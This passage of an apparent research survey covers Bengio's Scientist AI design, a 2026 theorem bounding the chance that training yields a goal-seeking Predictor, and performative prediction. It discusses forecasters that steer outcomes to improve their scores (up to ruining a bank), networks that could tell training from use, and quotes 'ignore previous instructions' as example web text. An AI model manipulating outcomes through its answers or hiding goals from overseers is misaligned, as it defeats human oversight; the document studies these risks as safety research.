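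The solution is therefore unique only in the ideal case, and any network that people could build would have some leeway in its answers. That leeway is dangerous only if the network coordinates its errors towards some end, because accidental errors carry no message. The design therefore needs a reason to think that training wouldn't teach the network to do this. In the meantime, rounding the answers would reduce the leeway. If a network accurate to within 0.02 reported only the nearest tenth, there would usually be only one value it could report, and never more than two.

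Some errors could also be much larger than 0.02. If the world model in our garden example never came up with the sprinkler, the system would be certain that it had rained. The paper compares the search for theories to someone with very poor sight looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They can tell how high they are standing, but not whether they have found all the peaks. The paper proposes starting the system with every theory that human scientists have put forward, so that it at least misses nothing already known. For smaller errors, where the system has found the right theory but got the details slightly wrong, the paper suggests putting a confidence interval around each probability. An interval based only on the theories the system has found wouldn't reveal a missing one.

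Bengio and his coauthors expect both kinds of error to shrink with more computing power. This is an attractive property, and the opposite of what they expect from agents, which they fear will become more dangerous as they become more capable. But it describes what happens in the limit of increasing computing power, and operators can't use it to tell how far their network is from that limit.

Written explanations aren't unique even in the limit, since many different paragraphs can correctly explain the same event. In the later version of the design that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, a generator writes freely and a neutral estimator evaluates the result. They argue that only the estimator has to be trustworthy, just as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. This protects readers from false explanations, but less so from a generator that selects true explanations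 for their effect on readers. To prevent that, the estimator would also have to predict what people will do after reading an explanation.

### A guardrail for other AIs

Judging the effects of an output is also the design's main near-term use. Before another AI acts, Scientist AI would list the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the action violates them, and block the action if that probability exceeds a set limit.

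Suppose an agent is about to delete some old backups, and the rule is not to destroy customers' records. The guardrail assigns a 90% probability to the interpretation that backups don't count as records and 10% to the interpretation that they do. The deletion therefore has a 10% probability of breaking the rule, and a limit of 1% would block it. A system that used only the likelier interpretation would have allowed it. The paper also suggests a stricter rule, which blocks any action that would be harmful under at least one reasonable interpretation. If the estimate itself is uncertain, the operators would lower the limit. For example, an estimate of 0.6% is below the 1% limit, but if it could be off by half a percentage point, the true probability might be 1.1%, and caution would require blocking the action.

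The guardrail can also check Scientist AI's own answers. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system internally estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and the chance of the same harm if it released nothing. The chance of harm from releasing the figure is 30%, which is far too high, so the system returns a "no prediction" symbol instead.

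For the short term, the 2025 paper proposes building a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model to suggest what might go wrong with a request. The full version would train from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up human goals. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a weaker filter can't reliably screen prompts for a stronger model, and that if the guardrail is equally capable, it's unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI. Bengio and his co-authors had already accepted that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. They still propose building one because companies may develop agents despite the risks.

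Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, to build the system. LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June, saying it was founded in response to evidence that leading AI models were developing dangerous behaviours such as deception and self-preservation. It began with more than 15 researchers and $30 million from backers including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and one of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organizations, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). By the time of Bengio's interview with Wiblin, it had raised about $35 million, but a version of the system on the scale of the leading models would cost billions.

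### Learning causes without acting

The most technical objection in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* concerns the causal theories. If two things tend to occur together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both. More data of the same kind won't show which is true. The post argues that a system can learn the right causal model only by acting or by starting from causal assumptions, and that Bengio has ruled out acting.

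A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede their effects and that people are usually right when they describe one thing as causing another. The author answered that the first assumption doesn't help much, and that a system relying on the second would only index what people already know.

The objection is right about passive data, but the AI doesn't have to be the one that acts. Published experiments already record what happened when somebody intervened. To obtain more, the paper proposes that Scientist AI suggest the experiments expected to reduce its uncertainty the most, and that people carry them out. In the garden, someone could check the grass after a dry night. Under theory A it would always be dry, and under theory B it would be wet half the time. If the theories start out equally likely, one check would provide, on average,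 about 0.31 of the 1 bit of information needed to decide between them. Measuring the rainfall again would provide none, because both theories predict the same amount. Relying on people slows the process, since the system has to wait for them to do the work.

The same critic doubts that anyone can construct a formal language that describes reality. The paper also allows theories in ordinary language, which avoids that problem but brings back ambiguity. The critic also warns that training on human writing produces a model that can play malicious characters. Separating claims from facts is supposed to prevent this in the full system, but the short-term guardrail, which starts from an existing language model, lacks that protection.

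*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that Bengio's description does not define the scope of the world model, which may or may not include human minds and social life. A guardrail would need to model both, because most of the harm it has to predict depends on how people behave. Controlled experiments on these subjects are often impractical or unethical, so the system would have to rely more heavily on the assumptions that the critic distrusts.

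## The 2026 argument that a trained predictor will not hide goals

An objective that rewards honesty doesn't guarantee an honest system, because training may produce a network with a different goal. In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed an agent that pursues exactly the reward its designers chose. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues argued that pre-training probably yields a predictor, because prediction is a simple goal, but they couldn't say how probable this was. Bengio and 15 co-authors released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* in June 2026 and revised it in July. The paper attempts to prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, the component of Scientist AI that returns probabilities.

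Fornasiere and colleagues had described the idea informally in March. A randomly initialized network has no goals, because pursuing one takes many coordinated choices that are unlikely to arise by chance. The ideal scientist that training aims for has no goals either. The remaining risk is that the network picks up a goal during training.

### Turning text into true statements

People write with goals, and a network that learns to imitate their writing may adopt those goals. Contextualization is meant to prevent this by having the Predictor explain the goals instead of copying them.

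In the 2026 paper, the Predictor handles only statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." "Hello!" is neither, so contextualization turns it into a statement that a particular person said "Hello!" The paper calls this kind of record a communication act and uses it for everything except measurements, program outputs and proofs. That includes moral claims, since people who disagree about whether moral claims can be true can still agree that someone made one. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", they are recorded as something somebody wrote rather than as an instruction for the Predictor to follow.

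Most of the records will be communication acts, but users will ask their questions in the factual form, which will be rare in the records outside science and mathematics. The design therefore includes a rule for the Explainer, a second network that proposes explanations. Whenever a record contains someone's claim that X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the explanations, and the Predictor must give it a probability.

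In the earlier example of the drug manufacturer, the separate probabilities imply that the chance of the announcement is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80, or 84.5%. If the Predictor gives 60% when queried directly, its answers are inconsistent, and the training objective penalizes the inconsistency. The Predictor can thus learn something about what is true from records of what people said.

This doesn't settle what "the drug works" means inside the network. Bengio (2025) named this problem in a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, when someone asked which part of the plan might prove hardest. He had arguments that the meanings of such variables wouldn't drift, but he couldn't completely rule out drift. He suggested testing whether the variables' meanings match those of the same words in an ordinary language model. The 2026 paper likewise lists stable meaning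 as an assumption that needs testing. It also gives requirements for contextualization but no algorithm for carrying it out.

### Honesty without a stake in the outcome

The prior, P₀, assigns probabilities to causal models, which are programs that describe how each fact about the world depends on others. Updating this prior on a dataset D_n of n contextualized records gives the Bayesian posterior:

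P_n(·) = P₀(· | D_n)

When a user asks about statement y in context x, the Predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of P_n(y | x). The paper calls a Predictor honest if it approximates P_n without taking the effects of its answers into account. An honest Predictor can still give wrong answers because P_n itself can be wrong.

Training minimizes an objective J(Q). The paper requires J(Q) to be zero when Q matches P_n on every question and positive otherwise, but doesn't construct a particular J. The paper also forbids any training signal that favours a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether real, predicted or desired. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes. It also rules out saving several versions of the network and keeping the one whose forecasts did best after release, since a forecast can do well by changing the outcome. Developers may add later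 events to the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

The paper makes this precise using futures that are equally likely under the prior. If developers swapped two such futures everywhere, training should proceed exactly as before, with the two exchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time, and the released forecast sets the odds. If the Predictor announces a 70% chance of a step to the right, that becomes the true chance, and the same is true of any forecast between 25% and 75%. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker while keeping every forecast accurate.

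To bring the marker to +5 from anywhere, the Predictor would have to favour steps to the right at both +3 and −3. A Predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike can't do this, because if it favours right at +3, it must favour left at −3. As noted in the paper, it could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

The paper imposes this symmetry on the training process rather than on each network, because a half-trained network will almost certainly break it by accident. This weakens the guarantee. If the starting point is also symmetric, training is exactly as likely to produce a Predictor that steers to +5 as one that steers to −5, but both could be common. The paper therefore needs a separate argument that training rarely produces a Predictor that steers at all.

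### The theorem and what it assumes

The designers first choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would, if released, raise the log-odds of H by α or more, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. For example, if H would otherwise have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance and A_safe is 2.3, a Predictor is dangerous if it raises that chance above about 1 in 100,000.

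This definition uses P_n's probabilities, so a Predictor that matches P_n doesn't count as dangerous for missing a real hazard that P_n also misses.

Next, sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, J(Q). Some fraction of each band is dangerous when the network's parameters are random. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band, and C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the fraction within a band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

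P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

The proof takes a few lines. In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction at the start, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average across the bands, so it obeys the same limit. With some invented numbers:

| Loss band | Dangerous at the start, per million | Dangerous after training, per million | Increase |
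| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| Middle | 5 | 50 | 10 times |
| Low | 2 | 80 | 40 times |

Here R_shell is 5 in a million and C_bad is 40, so the bound is 200 in a million. If training always ended in the low band, the true figure would be 80 in a million.

The theorem formally assumes only that some finite C_bad exists and that training can't reach any set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. With finitely many bands, the second assumption guarantees the first, because no fraction can exceed 1. But a C_bad of 200,000 in the example would give a bound of 100%, which tells nobody anything. The theorem is useful only if the product is small, and the authors acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. The rest of the safety case depends on further conditions:

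| Condition | Status |
| --- | --- |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad · R_shell | Proved, given the two formal assumptions |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band (small R_shell) | Argued informally, from the number of coordinated errors they need |
| Training doesn't favour them much (small C_bad) | Argued informally, from the lack of any reward for consequences |
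| J is lowest only at P_n, and safety questions get a minimum share of training | Design requirement |
| Deploying P_n itself behind the guardrail stays within A_safe | Assumed, to be checked for each H |
| Nobody has chosen the data or the prior to make P_n harmful | Assumed |
| The software around the Predictor chooses what to release by explicit, audited rules | Design requirement |
| For accuracy: the prior includes a correct model, the data are informative, the same causal laws govern past and future, words keep their meaning, and training converges to P_n | Required or assumed |

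The condition on P_n is harder to meet than it may look, because the guardrail checks each answer separately. A thousand answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.009 would all pass a limit of 0.01, but if their effects added up, they would multiply the odds of H by about 8,000. The authors suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment and leave the details to future work.

If training could continue until Q equalled P_n, safety would follow from that equality alone. The theorem covers the Predictors that real training produces, for which Q never exactly equals P_n.

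LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the paper, says the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. That is correct only if the conditions include small values of R_shell and C_bad. The release also says that the argument rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

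### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell applies only to harms that require many mistakes. To cause such a harm, the Predictor must repeatedly underestimate the danger on the right questions while staying accurate enough elsewhere to remain in its loss band.

Bengio explains this with the game of Go. If about one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes about 100 moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives a similar calculation for a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 misjudged messages per user, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

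The argument depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a harm requires 20 errors, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of occurring in a randomly chosen Predictor. The chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰ if the errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if one shared cause produces all of them. Even if only one Predictor in a million had a flaw that produced all 20, the chance would be about 10⁻⁶, or 100 trillion times larger than if the errors were independent.

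A goal is this kind of shared cause. A strong Go program's 100 good moves all come from the same search for a win, not from getting lucky 100 separate times. Errors can also share a cause without a goal behind them. For example, a Predictor that had slightly misunderstood the word "harm" could make the same mistake in every conversation.

### How the paper handles correlated errors

The paper states that its 1% figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. It defines R_shell as the actual fraction of dangerous Predictors, however their errors arise. This definition keeps the theorem correct, but the argument that R_shell is small then can't rely on the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure.

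An appendix offers a more careful estimate. Think of a Predictor's errors on d questions as an arrow in d dimensions, with a length fixed by its loss band. Suppose the harm involves m of those questions, and at least a share v of the arrow's squared length must fall on them. In the simplest case, where the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction and v is larger than m/d, the dangerous fraction is at most

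exp[−(d/2) · D(v ‖ m/d)]

where D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Suppose there are a million questions and a harm that needs errors of 0.5 on 20 of them. If the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.022, those 20 errors make up about 1% of the squared length, and the bound is around 10⁻¹¹³⁰⁰. If the typical error is 0.5, the 20 errors are not unusual and the formula gives no protection. So on this model, more accurate Predictors are less likely to be dangerous, a link the paper emphasizes.

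However, a network's answers come from the same parameters, so its errors on similar questions tend to be correlated. Suppose it had only ten independent ways to go wrong, one of which was to underestimate this kind of harm. If half the squared length had to fall on that one, the same formula with d = 10, m = 1 and v = 0.5 would give a bound of about 8%. The paper concedes that its estimate can fail if the harmful errors line up with changes to the network that barely affect its loss.

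Such changes may be easy to find. In the million-question example, the 20 harmful errors account for only 1% of the mean squared error, so training only weakly penalizes them. The minimum share for safety questions could help. If 1,000 questions bear on the harm and together get 10% of the training weight, the same 20 errors would roughly double the loss. But the designers would first have to identify those questions. The paper's requirement covers every question whose answer could change the probability of H, and for a superintelligent system nobody could be sure they had listed them all.

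R_shell also can't be estimated by sampling in practice. It describes randomly initialized networks that happen to have a given loss, including a very low one. Practically no random network predicts well, so nobody can collect a sample of those that do and count how many are dangerous. Ordinary random networks have no goals, but this is weak evidence about the extremely unusual ones that already predict well.

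### Whether training would favour a goal

The remaining defence concerns C_bad. Go programs learn to search for a win because training rewards winning, but the Predictor's training does not reward causing H. Training would therefore be biased toward dangerous Predictors only if they were accidentally linked to something it does favour, such as accuracy or consistency. The authors expect such links to be weak.

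The link may not be accidental, though. In the comments on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant objects that developers normally build predictors by fitting models to past observations, so there is no reason to imagine an advanced agent trapped in a box. Another replies that the best-fitting model is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that selects its outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. If that is right, the search for accuracy would itself favour goal-directed networks, and C_bad could be very large even if training never rewarded consequences.

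Neither participant gives evidence about real networks. The reply also infers wanting from planning too quickly. A network that predicts chess players well probably needs to search for good moves, but it can do that without caring who wins. Still, the network would then contain the machinery for pursuing goals, and the theorem assumes that training rarely connects that machinery to the Predictor's own answers. Hubinger and Christiano had the same disagreement about the counterfactual oracle in 2019. The 2026 paper names and precisely defines the disputed quantity, which should make it easier to study, but doesn't estimate it.

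The paper's other safeguard is that a goal should be hard to hide. The Explainer has to put its reasons into words, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each of them. A false chain of reasons that led to "this is safe" would have to contradict the Predictor's other answers somewhere, which would raise the loss. The paper acknowledges that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network could hold beliefs that never appear in an explanation. For that case, it relies on the rarity argument.

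Bengio's more limited claim about honesty is that a well-trained Predictor may withhold what it knows but won't confidently state a falsehood. The 2026 paper defines such a failure with a margin ρ. If ρ is 0.1, a failure is an answer above 95% when P_n is below 90%, or an answer below 5% when P_n is above 10%. The paper proves that the share of questions with such failures approaches zero as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to P_n on nearly all questions, so it adds little to that assumption. The result also limits only the share of failures, so a Predictor that failed on just 20 questions in a million could still fail on the ones that matter.

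A final objection is that P_n may itself give some weight to the hypothesis that a malign AI produced the data, as in the anthropic capture that worried Hubinger's team. The authors reply that P_n can contain a model of a malign agent without being one. They add that this hypothesis would predict harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This seems right for an AI that is expected to cause harm openly. It works less well for a simulation whose controller makes dangerous advice turn out harmless inside it. If P_n gave that possibility much weight, it would underestimate the danger of the advice in the real world, and the theorem would not rule out this error because it measures danger by P_n.

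### Experiments so far

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports no experiments but proposes some. Researchers could train many Predictors independently, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim would remain unproven if they found none. They could also test whether anything the training process can detect, such as gradient size, predicts which Predictors in a group underestimate harm. If so, C_bad could be large.

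LawZero's *Research* page describes one experimental study, on existing language models. The researchers masked some of a model's internal activations while it processed one sentence, or added random noise to them, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell masking from noise. One model, Qwen3-32B, could do this to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger.

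This matters for hidden goals because developers have used masking during training, while noise sometimes appears when a model is in use. A network that could tell the two apart might be able to infer whether it was being trained, which would be useful to a deceptive network. The study doesn't show that any model used the information this way, and it doesn't address whether the Predictor's training would prevent such use.

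An independent study, *Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026), comes closer to the design. It tested whether seven commercial language models already have the consistency that LawZero wants to train into the Predictor. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The sources' records imply a 25.8% chance that one of them, the Gazette, is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it's careless, so the overall chance should be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked each model for these probabilities in separate conversations, then compared its direct answer for the overall chance with the one implied by its other answers.

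The table gives, in log-odds, the average gap between the two and the average error of the direct answer. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Gap between direct and implied answers | Error of the direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
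| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Some of the gap came from answers that changed with the wording of the question. In four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol to a small degree, Potash also detected inconsistencies that persisted across three wordings. These mostly varied from item to item, and the models' small overall biases went in different directions. That is mildly encouraging for the rarity argument, which depends on errors being scattered. But none of the questions was about whether to allow a harmful action, so no model had a chance to pursue a goal by answering wrongly.

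In every model, larger gaps between the direct and implied answers went with larger errors. When the two differed by more than 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they nearly agreed. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign even when the correct answer is unknown. Consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy, since GPT-6.1 Sol's answers agreed closely with one another but its average error was about four times its average gap. Part of that error reflects how the model converted words such as "usually" into numbers, which some items did not specify. A Predictor that consistently underestimated one kind of harm could pass the same test, because the test only compares its answers with one another.

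## Predictions that change what they predict

A Predictor with no hidden goals and an accurate picture of the world can still change events by forecasting them. Perdomo and colleagues studied this effect in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Every design from the 2017 oracles to the 2026 Predictor has to deal with it.

Suppose that publishing a forecast p gives an event the probability

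f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

A petrol shortage becomes more likely when people hear that one is coming and fill their tanks. For example, if a published forecast of 20% makes the true chance 40%, and a forecast of 90% makes it 75%, both forecasts are wrong once people have read them. A fixed point is a forecast that is exactly right after people react to it, so f(p) = p, where f(p) is the true chance after a forecast of p is published. In this example, the only fixed point is 60%.

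An honest forecaster would report 60%, but one who is penalized by squared error can do better. Her expected penalty is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term is the squared gap between her report and the true chance. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if her report were exactly right.

| Published forecast | True chance once people read it | Penalty for the gap | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
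| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so it falls steadily as the forecast rises. Her best report is that the shortage is certain, although the true chance is then only 80%. Compared with the honest report, this adds 0.04 to the total for inaccuracy but subtracts 0.08 by making the outcome easier to predict. Episodic scoring doesn't prevent this, since the whole gain comes from the present answer.

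### What a better scoring rule can do

Another proper scoring rule would change the size of the distortion. Under the logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models on text, a forecaster that claims certainty and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. It therefore gets its best expected score by reporting about 82%, when the true chance is 71%.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response f that has no other fixed point but under which some other report scores higher. This can happen even when the true chance moves less than the forecast, as in the petrol example, where moving the forecast by 10 points moves the true chance by only 5. The paper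 also proves that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that the highest-scoring report is a fixed point between 0 and 1, and so honest, is zero.

The reason is visible in the general scoring recipe from 2017. With a convex curve g, the expected score for a report p is g(p) + (f(p) − p)g′(p), and its slope is

(f(p) − p)g″(p) + f′(p)g′(p)

At a fixed point the first term disappears, so the slope is zero only if the forecast has no influence there or the curve happens to be flat. For a yes-or-no event, squared error corresponds to g(p) = p² − p, which has a slope of 0.2 at 60%. Multiplying by the forecast's influence of 0.5 gives 0.1, the rate at which the petrol forecaster gains by exaggerating.

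The same expression suggests a partial remedy. When the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, its distance from the true chance is the forecast's influence times the absolute value of the ratio of g′ to g″, so a curve that bends sharply relative to its slope keeps the best report close to the true chance. With g(p) = e^(kp), the ratio is 1/k, and the best petrol forecast is 70% for k = 10 and 61% for k = 100. But with k = 100, the reward for accuracy is about 5 × 10²¹ times weaker around 10% than around 60%, so the rule would not work for training a system that also has to judge small risks.

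Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, suitable scoring rules can bring reports arbitrarily close to fixed points if the forecast's influence has a known limit. No rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. In their simulations with squared error, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. It constructs a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model where users can audit the forecaster.

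Since the trouble comes from the uncertainty term, another option is to penalize only the gap between the forecast and the outcome distribution it produces. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that an unbiased estimate of this difference can serve as a score that rewards honest forecasts. A single yes-or-no outcome isn't enough to estimate the squared gap, but two can be enough if the same forecast affects two towns in the same way and their shortages are otherwise independent. If Y₁ and Y₂ equal 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise, the product (p − Y₁)(p − Y₂) averages (p − f(p))², which is 0 for the honest forecast and 0.04 for the claim of certainty. This works for events that repeat, but nobody could calculate the score for a presidential election, which happens only once.

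### When several forecasts are honest, or none is

Honesty may still leave the forecaster a choice. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, where the chance of a run after a forecast p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the true chance of a run once announced. A score based only on the gap between the forecast and the true chance rates them equally, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank probably survives. Squared error is worse because it rewards the AI for announcing that a run is certain. That announcement raises the true chance to 94.6% and has an expected penalty of only 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%, so an AI that cared only about its score would probably ruin the bank.

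Developers could avoid that incentive by repeatedly retraining a forecaster on the results of its last forecast and treating those results as given. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss once its influence is counted, from a performatively stable one, which best fits the data that it produced itself. In the petrol example, retraining would move a first forecast of 50% to 55%, then 57.5%, and eventually 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues find that repeated retraining and prediction markets both end at or near fixed points, though the starting point can determine which one. For the bank, a first forecast of 55% would drift down to 10%, while 65% would drift up to 90%, so the process may lead to a bank run that nobody involved wants.

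Hubinger and colleagues worry about what a predictor would output if it took its own influence into account. Even one optimising only for the accuracy of a single prediction would favour outputs that lead to stable, easily predicted worlds, and the researchers point out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People might refuse to act on a prediction that looked catastrophic, but this would favour futures that merely look good to them. Refusing can also be difficult. If the predictor forecasts a fall in a share price, each investor does better by selling, although all of them would prefer the price to rise.

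For some questions, every possible forecast is wrong because announcing it changes the outcome. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, the government orders social distancing and infections stay low. Otherwise it does nothing and infections rise. A fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the true chance after it is announced, always exists if the true chance changes continuously with the forecast. Here the true chance jumps when the forecast crosses 50%.

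Their solution is a conditional forecast, which gives a separate prediction for each response. The forecaster says that infections will be high without distancing and low with it, and both statements stay true whatever the government decides. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions. The condition has to cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. If alarming forecasts also persuade people to stay at home without an order, a forecast that mentions only the order could still change its own accuracy.

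Scoring conditional forecasts brings back the incentive to mislead, because only the forecast for the option people choose can be checked. Suppose treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 20%. If a forecaster reports these rates honestly, doctors choose A, and her expected squared error is 0.24. If she claims that A never works, they choose B, and her accurate forecast of 20% for B has an expected squared error of only 0.16. Her false forecast for A is never tested because nobody uses A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail in this way.

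They can repair the incentive by paying the forecaster mainly for the outcome the decision-maker wants, with a suitably scaled bonus for accuracy. If she earned 1 for each recovery, she would earn more by recommending A. This may work well for a human consultant, but it largely defeats the purpose of an oracle. Hubinger and colleagues note that rewarding predictions for producing desirable outcomes amounts to building an agent.

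### Three ways to predict a world without the forecast

The earlier designs avoid fixed points by asking what would happen if the forecast had no influence. Suppose the petrol shortage has a 50% chance if nobody publishes anything. (A published forecast of zero is different, because it would reassure people.) The 2017, 2023 and 2025 proposals would all aim to answer 50%, but they give the system different grounds for the answer:

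| Proposal | World that the forecast describes | Grounds for the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual oracle, 2017 | An erasure hides this answer | Results from occasions when answers really went unread |
| Conditioned language model, 2023 | People agreed to ignore the output if a random number told them to, and it did | Generalization from text about other events |
| Scientist AI, 2025 | The AI doesn't exist, or its answer affects nothing | A causal model of what people would do |

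Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that are erased before anyone reads them. It doesn't need a model of why people hoard petrol. If shortages follow half of the erased forecasts, a forecast of 50% gets the best score.

A language model trained on old text has no comparable evidence. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the model's predictions never affected that text, so training didn't reward it for taking such effects into account. But for the same reason, training didn't teach it to ignore them. The text does include people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, and the model could learn to imitate that. A prompt saying that the output will be ignored relies on the model generalizing in one particular way, and users can't easily check that it has.

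Bengio and colleagues would put the supposition in the question itself, asking what would happen if, for example, the system immediately deleted its output, or people took some fixed precaution whatever the output was. The world model has to predict how people would behave without the answer. Records from before the AI existed would help, though less and less as its forecasts became part of ordinary life.

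Some versions of this supposition are safer than others. Supposing that the AI never existed may contradict training data that mentions its construction, which would leave the probability undefined. It would also change things unrelated to the question, such as what the AI's engineers and chips were doing instead. Supposing only that the answer to the present question disappears changes much less. The guardrail that checks answers before release would still account for the forecast's real effects, which the prediction itself leaves out.

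### Why the 2023 authors were pessimistic

Telling a language model that people ignored its output might lead it to infer a strange explanation, such as a deceptive AI that has already taken over, because people rarely ignore a powerful predictor. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to use a random number. People would really commit in advance to ignoring the output if, say, a quantum device produced a certain number, and the prompt would state that it had. The model could then attribute the ignored output to an unlikely but harmless random event.

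However, the model receives only a report of the number, and a deceptive AI could have hacked the device or faked the report. If the number comes up once in 1,000 times, and the model initially assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to an AI that would fake it, then after reading the prompt it should raise that probability to about 9%. Another problem is that people in the predicted world would see an event that is rare in reality but certain in a simulation built around it, so they might conclude that they were in a simulation and change their behaviour.

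A coin flip would shrink both problems. The probability of the deceptive AI would drop to about 0.02%, and heads would be weak evidence of a simulation. But the commitment would be genuine only if people left half of the model's answers unread.

Hubinger and colleagues consider other predictors a more serious obstacle. Armstrong and O'Rorke had already warned users not to consult a second oracle after an erasure, and in 2019 a forum commenter extended the warning to rival groups that each build an oracle for the same market.

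In an example with ten such groups forecasting the petrol shortage, the chance of a shortage is 30% plus half the average published forecast, or 50% if nobody publishes. Each group independently hides 1% of its forecasts. When one group's answer is hidden, some of the other nine are almost always public, so its oracle learns to expect 30% plus half of their average. If all ten learn this way, they settle on 60%, the fixed point that the erasures were supposed to avoid. With the bank's response curve, they could settle on a 90% chance of a run. The comment implies that the groups could fix this by using the same random number, so that they hide their forecasts together and learn the correct 50%, though rival trading firms seem unlikely to agree to that.

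Language models could also influence one another by prediction alone. If people read only model B, and B's answer depends on its prediction of model A's answer, then A's answer can matter even though nobody reads it. B doesn't even need to predict A's answer if the two models had similar training and tend to give the same answers. For example, suppose A's petrol forecast is hidden while an identical copy publishes its own. If A treats the copy's forecast as fixed at 60%, its best report is 60%. If A instead assumes that the copy's forecast will match its own, its expected penalty is again 0.3 − 0.1p, so the incentive to report 100% remains even though A's hidden forecast has no causal influence.

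Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users would probably have to condition on a world without any powerful AI, which is stricter than excluding only malign AI. They are somewhat more hopeful about this than about conditioning on the model's output being ignored. But as powerful AI becomes common, a world without it becomes a less plausible condition, and implausible conditions raise the probability a model assigns to being deceived.

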